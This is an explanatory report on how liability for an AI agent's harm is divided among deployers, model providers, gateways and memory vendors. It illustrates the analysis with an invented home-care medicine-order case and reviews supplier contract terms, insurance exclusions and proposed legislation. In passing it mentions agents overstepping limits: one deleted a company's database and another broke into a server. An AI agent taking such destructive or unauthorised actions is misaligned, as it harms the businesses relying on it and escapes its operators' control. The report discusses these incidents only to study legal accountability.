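According to Dillbary, Landes and Posner distinguished *joint care* cases, in which several parties each need to take precautions, from *alternative care* cases, in which one party's precaution is enough and should come from whoever can take it most cheaply (the cheapest cost avoider). In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), they argued that indemnity belongs in alternative care cases, where shifting the whole loss to that party gives it a strong reason to act.

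The home-care case could be one of alternative care. Suppose the memory vendor could reduce the risk to 1% by adding dates to its records, at a cost of €8,000 a year. Adding the remaining expected loss of €9,000 brings the total to €17,000 a year, compared with €29,000 for approval alone and €32,500 for both measures. The vendor would then be the cheapest cost avoider, and the last row of the table of shares would have to show the vendor bearing the €900,000.

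This firm has only €50,000, so that is the most it can lose in an accident. Cutting the risk by three percentage points therefore saves it €1,500 a year, far less than the €8,000 cost. Making it liable for the whole loss would not change this. A court might do better to put the loss on a firm that can pay and can insist on dated records, such as the system provider.

Some legal scholars say that the law's choice of a responsible party matters less than making that choice clear. Dillbary describes Alon Harel and Assaf Jacob's suggestion that if any of several bystanders could rescue a victim, the law could even assign the duty to the tallest. Proposals for a designated first payer in AI cases have a similar appeal, since one firm would know in advance that it has to act.

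Dillbary himself defends dilution in some cases. If every firm in a chain takes precautions, together they may cost more than the accident. Six firms that each spent €20,000 a year on checks would spend €120,000 to prevent an expected loss of €36,000. This is a good reason not to make every supplier check everything, but it doesn't justify having no firm check at all.

### One poor firm can make another careless

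Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect that can occur under joint and several liability. A firm with no money ignores the damage it may cause, which leaves a second firm facing the whole loss. If the second firm is rich, it has a strong incentive to be careful. If it has only moderate assets, the claim would bankrupt it anyway, so it may stop taking care too. Under several liability, it might have stayed careful because it could afford its own share. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better.

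Experiments partly support this. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* found that insolvency led to too little investment in care, and that which of two common rules worked better depended on how solvent the firms were. Results were more hopeful in *Several liability with sequential care* (Jacob, Lambert and Peterle, 2022), where participants acted one after the other. Those who went first invested much more in care than theory predicted, and too much when the second participant could not pay.

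*Multiple tortfeasors in high risk industries* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) models a pair of firms that looks more like an AI chain. One firm operates a risky activity, the other supplies its technology, and neither can pay for all the damage. The best way to divide the loss depends on the relationship between the two firms in the technology market, so a rule that suits a deployer and a small memory vendor may be wrong for the same deployer and a very large model provider.

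### When the figures are uncertain

The Shapley shares look exact because the invented case supplies every number. In a real case, the court would know only the €900,000 loss. The €300,000 is an estimate of the loss if the usual model had answered, and the shares change with it. The gateway's share would rise from €200,000 to about €267,000 if the estimate were €100,000, and fall to about €133,000 if it were €500,000.

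A court needs more estimates as the number of firms grows, because each possible group of firms has its own potential damage, and six firms can form 63 groups. Ferey and Dehez show that when each firm's wrong adds to earlier damage, as in *Webb*, the court needs only one figure per firm. The home-care case has the same mathematical structure. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a quick way to calculate similar shares when a shock spreads through a large network. But a fast calculation doesn't help if nobody knows the inputs. Ferey and Dehez give the example of asbestos, where a court would need to know how much risk each combination of exposures had created.

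The result also depends on what each firm should have done instead. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain extreme events in groups of AI agents, comparing each action with a baseline action that experts have marked as safe. A court would have to choose such a baseline for the gateway. If reasonable care meant returning an error, the gateway's share is €200,000. If it meant only sending a notice that the application would have ignored, the gateway's share is zero, and the other two firms pay €450,000 each.

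In cases like the two merging fires, no division passes the fairness test, because each firm would have caused the whole loss alone and so should pay all of it. The Shapley value still assigns half to each.

A firm can also have a causal share of the loss without being at fault. Suppose the court finds that the vendor took reasonable care by warning about old records, and so owes nothing. Under several liability, the patient might lose the vendor's €350,000. If the court instead treats the old record as part of the background and divides the whole loss between the other two firms, the Shapley value assigns €600,000 to the company and €300,000 to the gateway's operator.

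## How do contracts and insurance shift the loss?

A court's division of the €900,000 may not be the final one, because firms in the chain can agree in advance who will bear a loss. They mainly use four kinds of clause:

- A *warranty* is a promise about the product, for example that a memory service will work as its documentation describes.
- A *disclaimer* states what the supplier does not promise, such as accurate output.
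- A *liability cap* limits how much one party can recover from the other.
- An *indemnity* is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

The patient signed none of the suppliers' contracts, so a liability cap in those contracts does not reduce what the patient can claim. At most, a court may treat a disclaimer as a warning when deciding whether the supplier took reasonable care. The clauses matter more afterwards, when the firm that paid the patient tries to get its money back. FKKS, a US law firm, thinks many of the first big disputes about agents may be of this kind, between businesses and their AI suppliers.

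### What suppliers put in their standard terms

Real suppliers' terms show how such a dispute might go. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement cover models. Mem0's *Platform Access and Usage Agreement* covers a memory service, and OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) covers a gateway. LangChain's *Terms of Service* (2025) covers a platform for testing, deploying and monitoring agents. Its liability cap appears in *LangChain Terms of Service*, a record made by the monitoring site ConductAtlas in June 2026.

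| Supplier | Cap on what a customer can recover | Who answers for outputs and actions | Other firms' components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | The customer must judge whether outputs suit its use and need human review | Not responsible |
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | The customer is solely responsible for how it uses outputs | Not liable |
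| Mem0 | $100 or 12 months' fees under a signed order form, whichever is greater | The customer must check outputs and is solely responsible for the accuracy of its content | Not liable |
| OpenRouter | 12 months' payments, or $500,000 for indemnity and confidentiality claims | The customer is solely responsible for inputs, for its use of outputs and for what results | Model providers are not its subcontractors |
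| LangChain | 12 months' fees | The customer is responsible for all activity under its users' accounts | Not liable, even for how they work with its platform |

The caps look similar, but Mem0's counts only fees paid under an order form that both parties have signed. A business that signs up online and pays by card has no such form, so on a literal reading it can recover only $100, whatever it has paid.

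OpenRouter makes customers responsible for reviewing and accepting each model provider's terms. If a gateway with these terms reroutes a request, the customer may be relying on a second contract it has never read closely. Customers can restrict which models their staff may use, so a careful system provider could have ruled out the weak backup model.

Suppliers similarly shift responsibility for agents that act by themselves to their customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for oversight suited to the task. Vercel, a cloud company with its own AI gateway, announced new terms covering agents in *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026). According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Vercel disclaims responsibility for losses from actions that third-party tools, or its own AI functions, take for a customer. If an agent deleted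 a business's database, as happened to PocketOS, the business could claim little under that clause.

Some suppliers exclude dangerous uses. LangChain bans any use in which a failure could lead to death or injury, which would probably include ordering medicines. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A system provider that ignored LangChain's ban would breach its contract and have a weak claim against LangChain if something went wrong. The ban would not defeat the patient's claim, but LangChain could cite it as evidence that the company had no reason to expect medical customers.

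LangChain also bars customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about its platform. The ban protects it from unfair comparisons, but it could stop one customer from warning others that two components work badly together.

### Losses that the terms exclude entirely

Anthropic, OpenAI, Mem0 and OpenRouter also exclude liability for indirect or consequential losses and lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that OpenAI still had this exclusion in August 2026. If the home-care company lost clients because of the wrong order, it could not recover the lost income under these terms.

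The exclusion might also cover the money the company pays the patient. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods and which courts often apply to software, consequential damages include personal injury that results from a breach of warranty. A supplier could therefore argue that it owes the company nothing, not even the capped amount.

Even a clear breach of warranty may lead only to a repair or a partial refund. Mem0 promises reasonable efforts to fix its service if it does not work as documented. OpenRouter promises to correct the problem or, if it can't, to refund the unused part of the fee. The memory vendor in the home-care case had documented that its records could lag, so it may not have breached its warranty.

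Open-source licences go furthest in shifting loss to the user. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim. A liability cap tied to fees would be zero anyway, since the software is free. The Apache 2.0 licence has similar disclaimers but lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty or indemnity on their own behalf. A system provider that wants either for a free gateway therefore has to buy it from a firm.

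### Indemnities can send the loss back down the chain

| Supplier | Claims the supplier will cover | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid use of the service, or its outputs, infringed intellectual property | Claims about the customer's inputs and data, or about uses that Anthropic prohibits |
| OpenAI | The service infringed intellectual property | Claims about applications the customer built, its content, or use in breach of the agreement |
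| Mem0 | The technology infringed intellectual property (order-form customers only) | Claims about the customer's content or its users' conduct |
| OpenRouter | The service infringed a patent, copyright or trade secret | Claims about inputs and outputs, or about what the customer did in reliance on an output |

None of these four suppliers promises to cover personal injury claims. All of them also exclude, to varying degrees, intellectual property claims that arise from combining their product with someone else's. This is reasonable for a supplier, which cannot inspect every combination, but a customer building an agent has to combine products.

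The customers' promises are broader. If the patient sued a gateway with OpenRouter's terms, the gateway could ask the system provider to cover the claim, because it arose from a model's output. The 12-month cap does not apply to indemnities, and the $500,000 limit protects only OpenRouter. A small system provider could therefore owe a large gateway everything the claim costs it.

OpenRouter, the gateway, might not be able to use its indemnity to shift losses caused by its own negligence. Many US courts make one firm pay for another's negligence only if the indemnity clearly covers it, and OpenRouter's wording does not mention OpenRouter's negligence.

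### Where the €900,000 ends up

Suppose the home-care company pays the system provider €24,000 a year. The system provider, which serves many customers, pays the memory vendor €10,000 a year and the gateway €60,000. Every contract caps liability at 12 months' fees. These amounts are invented.

If the patient sues only the home-care company, and every later claim goes as well as it can for the firm bringing it, the money moves like this:

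1. The company pays the patient €900,000.
2. It claims against the system provider and recovers €24,000, the most its contract allows.
3. The system provider has now lost €24,000. It recovers €10,000 from the memory vendor and the other €14,000 from the gateway.
4. The gateway tries to recover its €14,000 from the backup model's provider and gets nothing, because the provider never promised that the model would catch every contradiction.

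The company bears €876,000, or about 97% of the loss. The gateway's higher cap doesn't reduce this amount, because the system provider can pass on only what it has had to pay. If the memory vendor and the gateway owed only a repair or a refund, the system provider would bear the remaining €24,000.

The company could recover much more by claiming contribution directly from firms with which it has no contract. The gateway's cap limits only claims by the system provider, so it would not apply to the company's claim. If the court divided the loss by causation and then by fault, as in one of the earlier calculations, the memory vendor would owe the company €250,000 and the gateway would owe it €150,000. The company would then bear €500,000 instead of €876,000. It has the least chance of recovering from its own supplier, because it agreed to cap that supplier's liability.

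The indemnities could then change who bears the loss. If the memory vendor and the gateway had terms like Mem0's and OpenRouter's, both could try to pass their shares to the system provider, which would face claims of up to €400,000. If the home-care company had made a similar promise to the system provider, the provider might pass those claims on to it, returning the loss to where it started. The loss would stay with the last firm that had promised to pay or, if that firm had gone bankrupt, with the firm it had promised to protect.

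### When courts refuse to enforce a term

Legislation protects the patient more than the firms. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which Singapore also applies, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The home-care company therefore could not use a term in its contract with the patient to avoid that liability. In the EU, firms also cannot contract out of product liability to injured people.

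Two businesses can still agree which of them will ultimately pay. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a plant-hire firm supplied an excavator and a driver, who negligently killed a man. The hire contract passed the liability to the customer. The English Court of Appeal upheld that term because the Act protects victims, and the man's widow had a right to compensation either way.

Courts can still strike down an unreasonable liability cap between businesses. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low. The trial judge put the loss at about £1.3 million, but the contract capped liability at £100,000. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance.

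A cap of €24,000 on a possible loss of €900,000 looks at least as harsh. But the system provider in the home-care case may be a small firm with little insurance, and the Act requires courts to consider its resources and the insurance it could have bought. The reasonableness test may not apply if foreign law governs the contract. Anthropic, for example, places its British customers' contracts under Irish law.

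German courts review standard terms strictly even between businesses, and a fixed cap on liability for breaching a contract's essential duties often fails. US courts give businesses more freedom. California law, which governs Mem0's contracts and most of Anthropic's outside Europe, does not let a firm contract out of liability for wilful injury. New York law, which governs OpenRouter's contracts, also makes caps unenforceable in cases of gross negligence. Neither rule would help a customer much if the supplier was only somewhat careless.

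FKKS expects courts to look closely at disclaimers by firms that in practice designed or controlled the agent. That approach would make sense for the gateway, which disclaims responsibility for the results of a model it chose itself.

### The case for letting businesses decide

Businesses can often divide risk better than a court. The IMDA group agreed that contracts are an effective and efficient way to settle who does what, and who bears which loss, before anything goes wrong. The home-care company knows that its agent orders medicines, can keep a pharmacist involved and can tell an insurer what the agent does, while the memory vendor may know none of this.

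Price is another reason. In the earlier example, the expected loss without extra precautions was €36,000 a year, but the memory vendor earns only €10,000 a year from the system provider. If the vendor bore the whole risk from just one of the system provider's customers, it would have to charge several times as much or refuse medical uses. Customers that only book meeting rooms might also pay for part of that risk.

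But this argument assumes that the firms know the risk and can bargain over it. The home-care company did not know that the model could change, and it never dealt with the gateway or the memory vendor. A small customer will struggle to find better terms if most suppliers offer a 12-month cap. The IMDA group worried that weaker parties, such as consumers, might end up accepting most of the risk. It also worried that agents make this old problem worse because they can do more and their faults are harder to prove.

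Mem0 and OpenRouter both let a signed order form override their standard terms, at least if the form says so expressly. A hospital group could probably negotiate a higher liability cap, but the home-care company would probably have to accept the published one.

Caps also weaken the incentive to take care. If the memory vendor's liability is capped at €10,000 and outsiders bring no direct claims against it, adding dates to its records would save it an average of only €300 a year, far less than the €8,000 cost. The vendor might still add the dates for fear of losing customers, but only if customers learned that the missing dates had caused the accident.

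Letting firms allocate losses by contract as they choose therefore makes most sense for losses that stay between well-informed businesses, such as a day's lost sales. It is much harder to defend when it leaves a small deployer as the only firm likely to pay an injured person. A better contract for the home-care case would raise the liability cap for personal injury, require the gateway to announce any change of model, and require human approval of medicine orders. FKKS notes that suppliers may themselves make human oversight a condition of the contract. The AI Act's written agreements could include some of these terms, but only for high-risk systems.

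### Insurance after the generative AI exclusions

The home-care company may be able to pass its €876,000 to an insurer. Commercial general liability insurance, which most US businesses carry, pays when a business is liable for injuring someone or damaging property. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in professional services. Technology policies mainly cover customers' financial losses and often exclude injuries. Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI, so insurers treated AI-related claims like any others.

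That began to change in January 2026. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

| Form | What an insurer can exclude if generative AI was involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
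| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate policies for products and completed work |

Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so two home-care companies with similar policies may be covered very differently. The first form would probably defeat a claim in the home-care case, because a language model drafted the order and the form applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase US courts usually read broadly. The company could argue that the real causes were an old record and a missing pharmacist, but neither would have hurt the patient without the model's output.

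The AI exclusion could also leave the indemnities uninsured. Standard general liability policies often cover a business that has promised to pay for injuries caused by another firm's negligence. A system provider that has made such a promise to its gateway might expect its insurer to pay, then find that the exclusion removes that cover.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could include a product that merely contained some. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time, so a customer's policy may not contain an exclusion even if the insurer has filed for one.

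Insurers worry more about thousands of simultaneous claims than about one large claim. Many businesses rely on the same few models, so a fault in one model can lead to many claims at once, whereas a fire in one warehouse does not make fires elsewhere more likely. If the weaker backup model had answered requests for hundreds of home-care companies during the outage, one insurer might have faced all their claims together.

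Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover through Armilla, a start-up, for businesses that face claims because an AI tool has performed badly. According to the Financial Times, the policy pays only if the tool falls below its expected performance. It might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, but it would not pay for a single mistake.

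This kind of policy works better when a single component deteriorates than when components combine badly. In the home-care case, the backup model and the memory service had only the weaknesses their suppliers had disclosed, so a policy that measured each component against its own past performance might pay nothing. The company would need cover for the performance of the whole agent, including its backup models, or for any injury the agent causes.

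The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that launched in 2025, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. An insurer that checks how an agent is set up can correct some of the weak incentives that caps create. For the home-care company, pharmacist approval costs €20,000 and reduces expected losses by €27,000 a year. If the insurer lowered the company's premium by €27,000 a year in return, the company would save money by paying for approval.

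An insurer that pays the patient can usually take over the company's claims against other firms, subject to the limits in the company's contracts. It could therefore recover no more than €24,000 from the system provider, although it could still seek contribution from the gateway. If AI exclusions become common in insurance policies, low liability caps may be easier to defend in the UK, because a supplier can argue that affordable insurance wasn't available for a higher cap.

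## What new liability rules have been proposed?

Under the supplier contracts described above, the home-care company could have to pay nearly all of the €900,000. The patient would first have to prove that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Some proposed reforms would change who pays or who has to prove what, while others would only make the firms and their actions easier to trace.

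| Proposal | Who pays the patient first | Who bears the loss in the end | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defined group of firms | Whichever member the patient chooses | The group, in shares that partly reflect control | The agent caused the illness |
| One designated first payer | The firm that the law names | That firm, minus what it recovers from the others | The agent caused the illness |
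| Presumption against the coordinating agent's developer | That developer | That developer, unless it rebuts the presumption | The harm came from work that its agent coordinated |
| Burden on each contributor, as in US clean-up law | The contributors | Each contributor, for any share it can't disprove | The firm contributed to the system that caused the harm |
| Compulsory traces and agent identity | No change | No change | The same as now, with better evidence |
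| A register of responsible firms | No change | No change | The same as now, but with the firms' names |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | The insurer or the fund | Everyone who pays premiums or levies | For insurance, whatever the liability rule requires; for a fund, an injury it covers |

### Strict liability for a group

The IMDA group considered making a defined set of firms, such as the model provider, the system provider and the deployer, strictly liable together. A victim could claim against any of them, and the firms would then divide the liability among themselves through contribution claims. The home-care patient would not have to find out why the model missed the care note. The group's example does not include memory vendors or gateways, so a legislator would have to decide whether to add them.

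Members who favoured this liked that victims could stay out of the technical dispute over shares. They also thought clearer rules would make people more confident about using agents and would encourage suppliers to define their products' uses more narrowly and add safeguards.

Other members worried that strict liability would leave firms with open-ended exposure. The law has usually reserved it for defective products and hazardous activities, which have a fairly clear scope, whereas an agent's mistakes can spread widely and unpredictably. Firms might stay out of some markets, and users might take less care if somebody else always paid. One reply was that a firm that releases an agent knows it is unpredictable, so careful testing should not excuse the firm. That is a fair answer to the complaint that careful firms would be treated like careless ones, but it does not reduce their exposure.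 The worry about users matters less in the home-care case, because the patient had no control over the agent and the company would still owe a contribution.

The group also discussed narrower versions. None of them clearly suits the home-care patient:

| Limit on strict liability | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses only | No strict liability claim if the law copied the EU AI Act's categories, since renewing orders probably isn't high-risk |
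| A cap on what each firm owes | With a cap of €500,000, the patient would need to claim from two firms |
| One step from the harm | Only the home-care company would be liable |
| Two steps from the harm | The system provider would be liable too |
| Business-to-consumer cases only | Doubtful, because the patient buys care, not the agent |

The group did not explain how to count steps, so each step in the table is one contract further from the patient. Two steps looks like the most sensible limit here. Liability would then reach the firm that chose the components, while general-purpose suppliers would face only contribution claims and the ordinary law. But this way of counting does not work for people like the cloud provider's customers in the group's example, who had no contract with anyone who built or used the agent.

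### One firm pays first

Contribution claims between technology firms could take years. The IMDA group therefore suggested that the law might require one firm to compensate the victim and let it recover money from the others. The choice of firm could depend on its finances or on how close it was to the harm. In the home-care case, the company is closest to the patient, but a large model provider is far more likely to have €900,000, so the two criteria favour different firms.

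The firm that pays first also takes the risk that the others are bankrupt or protected by liability caps. But it knows in advance that it will have to pay, so it can buy insurance, adjust its prices and insist on better records from its suppliers. This argument is good if the firm has some bargaining power, which a small system provider may lack against a large model provider.

### Shifting the burden of proof

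One rule Srinivasan suggests would apply to agents that hand work to other companies' agents. It would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The home-care order involved only one agent, so the closest equivalent to that developer is the system provider.

A developer decides which agents its own agent can call, and it can record what it sends them and what comes back. This weakens the objection a small developer might make, that it would have to answer for a much larger company's agent it had never heard of. The presumption would matter most when every component worked as intended, because the developer would have no faulty agent to blame. How much the presumption protected victims would depend on what counts as a rebuttal, which Srinivasan does not specify.

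Hilbert proposes borrowing from the US Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. Each firm that contributed to an AI system would be liable for its share, and a firm that thought it owed less would have to prove it.

US courts have accepted quite rough proof of this kind. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a 9% share of liability for railway companies that had owned part of a polluted site in California. The trial judge had multiplied three numbers: the railway land's share of the site (19%), the share of the time that the polluter had leased that land (45%) and the share of the contamination from the two relevant chemicals (about two-thirds). The result was about 6%, which the judge raised by half to allow for error.

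The gateway's operator could use similar evidence to show that its switch caused none of the first €300,000 of the patient's loss. The other €600,000 arose only because the old record, the weaker model and the missing check combined, so no firm can prove that it caused only a separate part. A court would have to choose a rule for dividing that amount or make each firm liable for all of it. Even so, the uncertainty would fall on firms that could have kept better logs. Hilbert notes that US compensation for radiation exposure also resolves doubt in the claimant's favour, by paying once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm.

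### Compulsory records and registers

Srinivasan also wants regulators to require traces and verifiable agent identities. Srinivasan argues that failures in automated trading and networks of connected devices have shown that firms need to build in traceability beforehand, because reconstructing events afterwards is unreliable.

A logging duty raises privacy and cost objections, and a firm that expects its records to show it was at fault may prefer to break the duty. Legislators could have courts presume that a missing record would have counted against the firm, much as the EU's product liability rules presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence.

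*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes a register of AI systems and data, each tied to an identified person or company. Each entry would include machine-readable legal terms, and software would check an agent's actions against them while the agent works. The home-care patient would benefit most from the names, because existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

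Dangerous agents may be the least likely to be registered. The paper recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. A pharmacy's ordering interface could easily enforce this rule, but the rule would not stop an agent that breaks into a server, as Alice's did. The paper lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question.

It also argues that strict liability would hinder the use of agents unless firms had this kind of infrastructure to manage and insure the risk. The EU will soon test that claim, because its strict product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 without any such register.

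### Insurance pools and compensation funds

Hilbert describes two US models for spreading losses when causes are uncertain. In the first, a tax on every vaccine dose finances a fund for people with vaccine injuries, and presumptions about causation make claims easier. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. In the second, nuclear operators must join a common insurance pool.

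A fund for agents could pay the home-care patient without waiting for anyone to reconstruct the order. But its designers would first have to decide which injuries it covers. That is easier for vaccines, which have a limited set of known side effects, than for software that can do tasks as different as ordering medicine and deleting a database.

A flat levy would also give firms little reason to be careful. If 1,000 similar companies shared all losses equally through a fund, a company that prevented €27,000 in losses a year by requiring pharmacist approval would lower its own levy by only €27. Hilbert argues that a fund should complement claims based on fault, not replace them. The fund could recover its payments from careless firms or charge more to companies that don't require approval. Under compulsory insurance, insurers could charge those companies higher premiums.

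### Lawsuits as White House policy

In March 2026, the White House published a framework for federal AI law. According to The Fulcrum, it opposed making developers responsible when others misuse their tools, and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules. By autumn, the administration was presenting lawsuits as its preferred safeguard. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law works better than new rules.

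This policy depends on victims being able to win under existing law. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, with nobody liable for it. The main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. Stanciuc adds that it is unclear whether the model's maker or the business using it would be to blame. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise found no clear answer in current rules.

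At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, though he thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already support some civil cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill counts a system's unexpected behaviour as part of its design. It also covers financial loss, which US product liability law usually does not. But only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could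 sue, so a company such as PocketOS probably couldn't.

A deployer has the same liability as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer is a party and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be held liable instead, and has a right to recover the money from the developer.

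Senator Josh Hawley's office compares the bill to the law on toys, which lets parents sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. Its supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the company Bria AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an article by the law firm Leake & Andersson, identifies a weakness in the drafting. The bill lets a victim succeed without describing a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but does not define that phrase.

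Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act, as *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would face the same liability for recklessness. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

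Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Alice's agent might have broken into the server even if every firm had been careful. In that case, the victims would probably have no claim against the developer under the Hawley–Murphy bill, but they might have one under the CLAIM Act.

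Neither bill is likely to pass easily. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call. Separate bipartisan talks concern a broader safety bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a possible "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty might improve safety, but it would not by itself compensate anyone. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the safety bill the most likely route to legislation in 2026, despite arguments over how far it should go.

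Federal legislation could also remove protections that victims already have. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, another Senate draft would create new claims against developers but limit states' own AI rules, possibly including California's AB 316. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, Rossini (2026) still finds important gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

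### Two rules applied to the medicine order

Suppose a new law makes all the firms in the home-care chain strictly liable and names the system provider as the first payer:

1. The patient shows that the agent's order made them ill, without having to prove carelessness or a defect.
2. The system provider pays the €900,000.
3. It claims contribution. If the court divides the loss by causation and then by fault, as in the earlier calculation, the memory vendor owes €250,000, the gateway €150,000 and the home-care company €500,000.
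4. If the 12-month caps limit these claims in both directions, the provider recovers only €10,000, €60,000 and €24,000. It bears the other €806,000.

The patient is much better off, but most of the loss has moved from one small firm to another. To prevent this, the law would have to override the caps, at least for personal injury. If the memory vendor had only €50,000, the provider would still be €200,000 short. Compulsory insurance for the vendor could cover that shortfall.

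Under the AI LEAD Act, the same case might go like this:

1. The patient sues the system provider and the home-care company, and argues, as under existing US law, that the agent should have required approval for any order from a backup model.
2. The court dismisses the company. The system provider's manual allowed customers to turn off approval, and the bill does not treat a use that the developer intended as modification or misuse.
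3. If the patient proves the claim, the system provider pays.
4. If the system provider is bankrupt, the company can be liable for the full amount instead. Its right to reclaim the money is then worth very little.

The company's liability under the bill would therefore depend on the system provider's finances, even though the company was the one that stopped checking repeat orders. The patient might still sue the company for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides only state rules that conflict with it. The company would argue that such a claim conflicts with its right to dismissal.

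The bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the gateway and probably the memory service, so the patient could sue their makers as developers too. But the bill only has rules for dividing responsibility between a developer and a deployer, not among several developers. It also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer. The system provider uses the gateway to serve its own customers, so it may count as the gateway's deployer and be able to recover more than the €60,000 cap.
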